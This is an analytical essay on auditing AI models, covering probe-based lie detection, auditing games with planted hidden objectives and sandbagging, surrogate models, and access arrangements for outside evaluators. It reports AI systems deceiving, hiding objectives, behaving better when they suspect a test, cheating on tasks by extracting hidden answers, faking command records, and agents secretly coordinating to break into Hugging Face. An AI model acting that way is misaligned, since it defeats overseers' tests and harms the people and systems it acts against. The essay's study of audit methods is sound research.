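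Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible prompts to test them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase will probably pass the audit. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to the internals can use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability comes back.

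*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, argued that audits need at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on models of any design, provide evidence about the actual system, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. But neither measured how much an auditor gains from each additional level of access.

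### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho provide such measurements. They trained probes to do an auditor's job and varied each probe's access (how much of the model was visible to it), data (how many queries it learned from) and compute (how many parameters it had).

In one audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because a fairness gap depends only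 on the model's outputs, and extra queries give the auditor more outputs to average.

Another audit looked for a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing each substitute input so that the model's yes-or-no prediction flipped while its confidence stayed about the same. They scored the probe by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

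A probe given only the model's prediction had an AUROC of about 0.5, however many queries it used. Averaged over the amounts of data and compute, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of the real input that later layers lose.

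How much access the auditor needed depended on how the developer cheated. When the developer substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the model's raw score was close to zero, and the auditor could detect nearly every substitution from that score alone. The simulated developer also handed over genuine activations, though from the wrong input. A more determined developer might forge them, which would be harder, but the experiment did not test this.

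### Lies told by four language models

The third audit is the most relevant to interpretability because it used full-size language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion weights), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). Each model was asked whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt told it either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe had to detect the lies from the question and reply, without access to the system prompt.

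The probe first received only the text of the reply. A summary of the probabilities the model had given to its own words was then added, followed by activations from up to six layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
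| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer, which added 0.13 on average. Each later layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with no layers and 3,000 transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

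These figures probably exaggerate what a real auditor would gain from activations, because the black-box auditor was very weak. It was a probe with no general knowledge, and it received only a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order. One of Llama's lies was that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish, which anyone with an encyclopaedia could catch from the text alone. The activations helped because they carried knowledge that the probe lacked. They would still be valuable when the auditor can't look up the answer, for instance when the question is about the model's own aims.

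The activations may also have revealed the instruction to deceive. The model had read the system prompt before it replied, so its internal numbers could carry traces of the instruction as well as of the lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho raise this possibility themselves, and they tested the finished probes on other kinds of lie:

- Under "harm pressure", a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about weapons or cyberattacks. In one version the model lies by picking an answer it doesn't believe.
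- In the other version, it lies by denying that it knows the answer.
- In the "convincing game", the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally says it is, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

With all the data and all six layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. The table gives each model's results, first with the reply text alone and then with full access. A dash means the dataset had no usable lies of that kind from that model.

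| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a wrong answer | 0.411 → 0.492 | 0.455 → 0.471 | 0.530 → 0.743 | – |
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.539 → 0.559 | 0.405 → 0.678 | 0.628 → 0.870 | – |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.725 → 0.806 | – | – | 0.654 → 0.793 |

The probe did better with full access than with text alone in every case, but for Llama and Mistral it still did no better than chance on wrong answers. For those two models, it did best with word probabilities and no hidden layers. Qwen's 0.870 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the honest replies in that test admitted to knowing the answer, so the probe could score well by recognising a denial. When Goyal, Cen and Ho kept only replies that denied knowledge, some honest and some not, the figure dropped to 0.624.

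Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level that included hidden layers, probably because the extra data fitted the probe more closely to one kind of lie. An auditor looking for a lie of unknown type therefore can't assume that the near-perfect scores in the first table will hold. Access to the internals makes a good detector possible, but someone still has to collect the right training examples.

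### An exchange rate between access and data

If two combinations of resources give the same result, an auditor who is short of one resource can make up for it with another. Goyal, Cen and Ho call the rate at which one resource replaces another an exchange rate. They find it by drawing level curves, which join combinations with equal scores, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height.

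Mistral gives the clearest example. With the largest probe, each of these combinations has an AUROC of about 0.88:

| Access | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | 3,000 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 180 |
| The same and four hidden layers | 100 |

Along this curve, access to the first hidden layer replaces 2,820 transcripts, and access to the next three layers together replaces another 80. A company that refused to reveal any activations could in principle make up for it by allowing the auditor more queries, and a company worried about the cost or privacy of thousands of queries could reveal the activations of one layer instead.

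Extra transcripts don't make up for less access in every model. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities give about the same score as 100 with one layer, roughly 0.93. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities give 0.884, while 100 with one layer give 0.983, so no amount of data in the experiment makes up for lacking the layer. The same is true for Llama. A regulator who set the access requirement by testing Mistral would set it too low for Qwen.

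The small gain from adding layers beyond the one nearest the output may partly reflect the method, and on Mistral it may even be overstated. To keep the probes small, Goyal, Cen and Ho compressed each layer's thousands of activations into 256 numbers. When they gave a simpler probe the uncompressed layer nearest the output, it reached 0.994 on Mistral with 3,000 transcripts, and adding the other five layers raised this only to 0.997. So on Mistral, those five layers seem to have helped the original probes mainly by restoring information lost in compression.

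### Searching for a hidden objective

In these audits, the auditor always knew what to look for, whereas in an auditing game one group plants a flaw in a model and other groups try to find out what it is. In the best-known example, from 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

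The game can't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the game inspired their method of planting behaviours, which is to train a model on documents that describe the behaviour. If the game's training data also contained such documents, a team could have found the objective by searching the text, without examining any activations. Only one team worked without the extra access, so its failure could also reflect its skill or luck. A better design would assign several teams to each of four conditions: weights alone, data alone, both and neither.

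*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as needed without remembering the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russian interests. They made 56 models by combining each behaviour with two ways of planting it (documents describing the behaviour or example conversations) and two methods, one weaker and one stronger, of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

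With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools left the internals alone and changed the form of the prompt:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Letting the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |

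In all three cases, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than chat, and the agent never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The five tools that used internals did less well. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3 per cent across all the models. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

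Results for individual models varied more than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, and in 8 when it could read features from a sparse autoencoder. Several of those features concerned regulation and criticism of government. With two of the black-box tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used internals helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then worked out the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

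Extra access can't leave an auditor with less information, so when a tool lowers the success rate, the drop reflects how the agent uses it. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025 that often failed to use good evidence. In an audit of a model that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might do better with the same features.

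The black-box tools also succeeded partly because of how the flaws were planted. Raw-text continuation found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours planted through documents when the concealment training was weak, presumably because the model reproduced something like the documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind a real hidden flaw would resemble. Access to internals seems to help more when a model hides an ability than when it hides a preference. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that probes detected deliberate underperformance better than black-box methods did, but the probes raised false alarms and the auditors still could not reliably identify the underperforming models.

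These experiments support Casper and colleagues' point that, for some questions, no number of queries makes up for missing internals, as the cheating-developer audit showed. But their paper's title is too general, because outputs are enough to measure a fairness gap, and in *AuditBench* an inventive questioner did better than a clumsy one who had access to the model's internals.

The increases in access that helped most were fairly small. Most of the gain in lie detection came from a single layer of activations, which a developer could return from its own servers. The best tools in *AuditBench* needed only more control over the prompt format. Many commercial chat services don't offer this control, so an auditor with an ordinary account may have less access than these experiments counted as black-box.

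### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

A surrogate is an open-weight model that researchers study in place of a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tested how well surrogates work, using eleven models: four Llamas, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Their method relies on the log-odds, which measure exactly how far a model's final activations favour one answer over another. Anyone who can see the two answers' probabilities can calculate the log-odds, and some APIs make this possible. The toy model with the two-word vocabulary gave "Paris" 88 per cent and "Lyon" 12, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 88 divided by 12. This is about 2, the difference between their scores of 7 and 5.

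For their main test, Chlenski and colleagues used 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. They calculated a model's log-odds of "true" against "false", then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recalculated them. The change is the sentence's attribution, which measures how much the answer depended on it. If deleting the opening sentence lowers the log-odds from 2 to 0.5, that sentence's attribution is 1.5. A second model's log-odds might also start at 2 but drop by 1.5 only when the closing sentence is deleted, in which case the two models give the same answer for different reasons.

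Chlenski and colleagues compared models by *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. For the typical pair, *r*² was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for attributions. The closely related Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.956 and 0.826. Repeated measurements of the same attributions agreed at 0.913 or better, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement between models. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168.

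This looks like strong evidence that models agree on what the answer is and disagree on why. Most of the gap disappears, though, once the correct answer is taken into account:

| Questions compared | Agreement on answers | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
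| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Suppose two good models both have log-odds near 5 when the answer is "true" and near −5 when it is "false". Their log-odds will match closely over all the questions, even if one model's confidence on a particular question doesn't predict the other's. The 0.718 is therefore largely due to both models tending to be right. This doesn't inflate the agreement between attributions, because each attribution compares a prompt with a shortened version of the same prompt. The last two rows understate the agreement, because keeping only the questions that both models get right leaves a narrow range of answers.

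The attribution figures are more informative for interpretability, and they are fairly steady, between 0.43 and 0.56. An open model accounts for about half of the variation in what another model's answers depend on, so it is a reasonable source of hypotheses about a closed model but a poor substitute for evidence from the closed model itself.

A surrogate does better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for chance and 63 per cent for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's accuracy was only 47 per cent. Results were similar for the six other models they studied through an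 API, though three of those were Llamas, whose weights are public. Selecting prompts on which the surrogate was confident didn't improve accuracy.

### Why similar attention patterns can mislead

Researchers who have the weights of both models can compare their internals directly. They often compare attention, the set of numbers that determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a typical *r*² of 0.904 averaged over the whole network. Even the smallest Qwen, whose answers differed from those of nearly every other model, attended to much the same sentences.

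But attention in one model had almost no relation to attributions in another, with an *r*² of 0.002. The sentences a model attends to are generally not the ones that change its answer. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion, meaning that attention, the signal that required the most access, was worse evidence about causes than a test that needs only word probabilities.

Their explanation is geometric. Deleting a sentence moves the model's final activations by some distance in some direction, and the change in log-odds is

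Δℓ = ‖Δ*z*‖ · ‖*v*‖ · cos θ

Here Δ*z* is the movement of the activations, *v* is the direction that separates "true" from "false", and θ is the angle between them. Suppose *v* has length 1 and a deletion moves two models' activations by the same distance, 10. If cos θ is 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the log-odds change by 1 in opposite directions. The measured distances correlated strongly between the models, with an *r*² of 0.843, but the directions correlated only weakly, at 0.201. Most of the cosines were close to zero, so a small difference in angle could change whether a sentence counted for or against an answer.

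The inversion applies to attention more than to internals in general. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences only from the passage and not from the instructions, the distance moved in one model accounted for 42.5 per cent of the variation in the size of another's attributions. They also didn't test activation patching or sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers would trust more than attention. Deleting sentences shows which inputs matter, but not how the model computes with them. Two models could contain the same mechanism and still give different weight to a sentence.

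### Which mechanisms recur in other models

To say that a mechanism found in Llama also exists in Claude, a researcher first has to decide what would count as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they sit in the same layer, or the same proportion of the way through the network.
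- **Development:** they appear at the same stage of training.
- **Relation:** they connect to other parts in the same way.
- **Configuration:** their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum. The other correspondences strengthen the case and tell researchers where or when to look.

Induction heads satisfy four of the five. An attention head is a part of a layer with its own attention pattern, and an induction head continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" appears again, the head uses the first occurrence to make "Lovelace" a more likely next word. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads sit at similar relative depths, emerge at similar points in training, and work with another head that tracks the previous token. Trott suggests that they recur because continuing a repeated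 sequence directly helps predict the next token, which every language model learns to do.

Trott then ran a test on a simpler part, the "1-back" head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one. To measure how strongly a head *h* does this in a sentence of *n* tokens, he averaged its attention to the preceding token:

*Rₕ* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σ *Aₕ*(*i*, *i* − 1)

The sum runs from the second token to the last, and *Aₕ*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to the token before it. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.8.

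He applied this to Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. EleutherAI has released nine versions of each size that differ in their random seed, which sets the weights at the start of training, and published checkpoints for all of them. In every size, 1-back heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier and became stronger. But among the smallest models, the head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, although the design and training data were identical.

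This is a favourable case, as Trott acknowledges, because the head does something very simple and all the models come from one small family. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model relies on them, and the *Surrogate Fidelity* results give reason not to assume that it does. Even so, if position can change with the random seed, researchers have little reason to expect components at the same location in Llama and Claude to have the same function. A claim that models of a certain kind develop a certain function is more likely to carry over.

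Trott's explanation for induction heads suggests which functions those might be. Every developer trains its models to predict text, so mechanisms that serve prediction should be common across models. Developers differ much more in the later training that teaches a model when to refuse, how to describe itself and what to conceal. Auditors care most about these behaviours, and surrogates may be least reliable for studying them. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

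One objection to looking for general mechanisms is that automated tools may soon analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the results. Outsiders also couldn't apply the tools to closed models. Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, who thought that if models mostly didn't share mechanisms, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

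Outsiders can check a surrogate against a closed model if the closed model's API returns word probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs return none. The developers could allow this check by returning the probabilities, without revealing any activations. Until they do, a researcher who studies Llama to learn about Claude can't use this method to test how well Llama stands in for Claude.

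## How outsiders have been given access to closed models

Developers sometimes give selected outsiders more access to a closed model than ordinary customers get, mostly so these outsiders can look for dangerous abilities before a release. These arrangements are the closest thing so far to structured access for interpretability research.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access to models this research required. Interpretability required the most. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, 9 studied open-source models, 2 used a mixture, and none relied on an API alone.

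The review probably overstates how much of this research happens inside companies, because Bucknall and Trager started with publications from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. Even so, company researchers used internal models in 26 of their 37 papers, compared with 1 of 18 by academics.

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined whether a project went ahead. One researcher described work on variable binding, in which a user tells a model that *x* stands for one word and *y* for another, and the model has to keep using the letters correctly. GPT-4 did this easily, but open models with about 20 billion weights struggled, so the researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism in those models. Open-weight models have since improved so much that this particular obstacle has probably gone.

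The interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability research could work through an API. One thought that researchers could map where a computation happens, as they do with activation patching, without seeing the numbers themselves. Another thought that any such service would reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. These would offer output scores, fine-tuning, stable versions, information about training, and sets of related models that differ only in size or training. The list doesn't include activations, so an API built to it would have helped people who test behaviour much more than people who study mechanisms. The omission made some sense in 2023, when their interviewees thought interpretability techniques weren't ready for the largest models, but less sense a year later, after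 Anthropic had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Access levels and the European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits the developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their riskiest models. The code doesn't define "appropriate", but it recognises three standards that a developer might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to one of their three levels of access, from black-box to white-box.

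| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it before release, read its reasoning, switch safety filters off, and try versions from earlier in training or without safety training | At least 20 working days | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it picks words, and see word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | At least 20 working days | State of the art |
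| 3 | Also read activations and gradients, and fine-tune it towards any goal | More than 20 working days | More innovative |

Evaluators at higher levels also get more information, such as detailed descriptions of the company's own tests at level 2 and a breakdown of the training data at level 3. Charnock and colleagues admit that the Code can be read in other ways. Their evidence for level 2 comes from privileges that different companies granted at different times, several of them in 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show that any single evaluator has had all the level 2 privileges.

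Activations appear only at level 3, so a developer could meet the "state of the art" without allowing probing, activation patching or sparse autoencoders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts a selection of activations at level 2. The difference matters because a single layer of activations provided most of the benefit in the lie-detection experiments.

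When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The arrangements evaluators have described since then don't include access to activations either.

Tying the standard to current practice may discourage companies from changing that practice. Full access to activations counts as "more innovative" because nobody has tried it on a closed model. If one company allowed such access, it would start to become the state of the art, and that company and its competitors might then have to offer it every time, so each has a reason not to go first.

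In practice, access also falls short of the parts of the Code that are easier to meet. The Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

In the United States, leading developers have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors can be given different amounts of access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes basing access on how much assurance an audit is meant to provide. At the lowest of its four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole, which can include model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two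 levels aren't yet feasible. If a company hires an auditor at the lowest level, interpretability researchers may be no better off.

### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research tests models for deception and works with the leading developers before they release new models. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (20 May 2026), it argues that tests of a model's outputs are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them as tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, evaluators can't infer from good results how it will behave with real users.

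Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary customer couldn't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning and having the model continue from the edited text.

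Reading or editing a model's reasoning can address a suspicion of being tested only if the model writes it down. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5 per cent of cases where the model didn't mention it, compared with 0.8 per cent where it did.

Apollo therefore asks for access to activations as well as the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same access as in-house ones. If a developer's own staff suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by altering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same on the developer's servers, unless the developer can show that they don't need to.

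The Code may already support part of this request. Hurel and colleagues read it as promising outside evaluators access to internal components where appropriate, but Apollo Research cites the passage on activations as a provision for in-house evaluators.

The o3 experiment is good evidence that the problem is real, since the only thing that changed was whether the model considered that it might be being tested. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Apollo thinks that training can hide a bad intention more easily in a model's text than in its activations. But the lie detectors that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, so a probe could miss a model's awareness of testing. The o3 experiment also didn't need activations. Letting evaluators edit a model's reasoning would be useful and a smaller concession than the one Apollo asks for.

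### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided: API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the model as a coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This covers most of level 1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The list does not include access to word probabilities, fine-tuning or activations.

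METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

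METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such misbehaviour, because a company that notices obvious faults might also notice worse ones. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It writes that a normal pre-release evaluation cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to internal systems.

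METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

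METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In early 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's involvement. Both have open weights, so METR didn't need the company's permission.

### Six days at OpenAI

A month after the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

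The investigators had seven agreed questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

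OpenAI gave outsiders about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate through a software store they all used. Around 700 joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained command records the agents had faked.

The selection of transcripts affected what the investigators understood. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was the name of an agent, usually the one that organised much of the work. OpenAI cooperated throughout, so a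 partial selection of evidence can mislead even when a company isn't hiding anything.

METR had recently set out the requirements for a full investigation of such an incident, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The terms at OpenAI met some of these requirements.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
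|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts for the vast majority of agents on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining without parts of the data to find the cause | Outside the agreed questions |

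The main model was unreleased, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model under slightly different conditions, let alone look at its activations. The conclusions about the agents' motives therefore rest on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview suggest that such writing can leave things out.

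OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published findings, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts of raw reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they point out. METR also acknowledges that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that a harsh account might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access, though it stands by its conclusions.

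OpenAI could set these terms because the law didn't require it to give anyone access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* points out that the break-in didn't even trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

METR had obtained wider cooperation a few months earlier, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information for a May 2026 report. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Developers can evidently let outsiders work with unreleased models, at least when several developers do so together.

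### Working for the developer, and checking its findings

The 2023 survey suggests that the surest way to examine a closed model's internals is to work for the company that owns it. Outside researchers can sometimes get access by collaborating with the company. Of the ten papers in the survey that universities and companies wrote together, four used the company's internal models. A fellowship at a developer could give a researcher the same access for a few months.

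These routes let skilled people work on the right models, but the developer chooses who gets access and what they study, and may restrict what they publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes a similar choice in auditing, between a few evaluators embedded in a company and a larger number of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

Outside researchers can check only parts of what a company's staff publish about a closed model's internals. For example, Anthropic measured awareness of tests in Claude Mythos Preview, and suppressed the activation patterns associated with that awareness in both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the models had been behaving better partly because they suspected they were being tested.

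Outsiders can repeat the method on an open-weight model by collecting pairs of prompts, one resembling a test and the other real use, and finding the pattern of activations that separates them. They can then suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the method works on at least one model. The o3 experiment provides another kind of support, because it edited text instead of activations and found an effect in the same direction in a different company's model.

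Outsiders can't check the 6.5 per cent figure, however. If the probe wrongly reported awareness in 5 per cent of transcripts, a model that never suspected a test would still score 5 per cent, so most of the reported figure could be error. A researcher could estimate the error rate by running the same probe on transcripts from real use, where the model has no test to recognise. Anthropic's staff can do this, but nobody else can repeat it without access to the model. Using another tool, which describes activations in words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tools and how much from the prompts.

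The suppression experiment has a similar weakness, because altering activations can damage a model's behaviour in general. This happened in *AuditBench*, where a tool meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have. To check for this, an outside team would want to alter the activations by the same amount in random directions and see whether misbehaviour still rises.

Anthropic could allow some of these checks without sharing any activations. An outside researcher could submit prompts without saying which were tests, and receive only the probe's reading for each. This would show whether the probe can distinguish tests from real use on prompts Anthropic didn't choose. Finding out why the probe makes mistakes would still require looking at the activations.

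### Why developers refuse, and what might persuade them

Developers worry mainly about trade secrets, theft of the model and the staff time that outside access would take. RUSI discussed these concerns with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, in a project that Google supported. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. An evaluator could also leak information by accident, lose a password, or keep access after the work ends.

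The worry about trade secrets has a mathematical basis. Charnock and colleagues base their warning about output probabilities on work by Carlini and colleagues from 2024. The toy model with two final activations shows the basic idea. Give it a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. It then computes 1,000 scores for each prompt as

*s* = *Wa*

where *a* is the list of two activations and *W* is the fixed table of output weights, with 1,000 rows and two columns. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same two columns. Someone who collects enough lists will find that two patterns are sufficient to rebuild all of them, and can conclude that the last layer has two activations. Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant for each prompt, so they reveal almost as much. In a real model the answer would be several thousand, which tells a competitor how wide the network is.

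Charnock and colleagues write that access to a model's activations and gradients makes it easier to work out its parameters, potentially including some of its weights. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies could manage the risk as other industries do, with temporary accounts, records of everything an auditor opens, non-disclosure agreements and supervised rooms.

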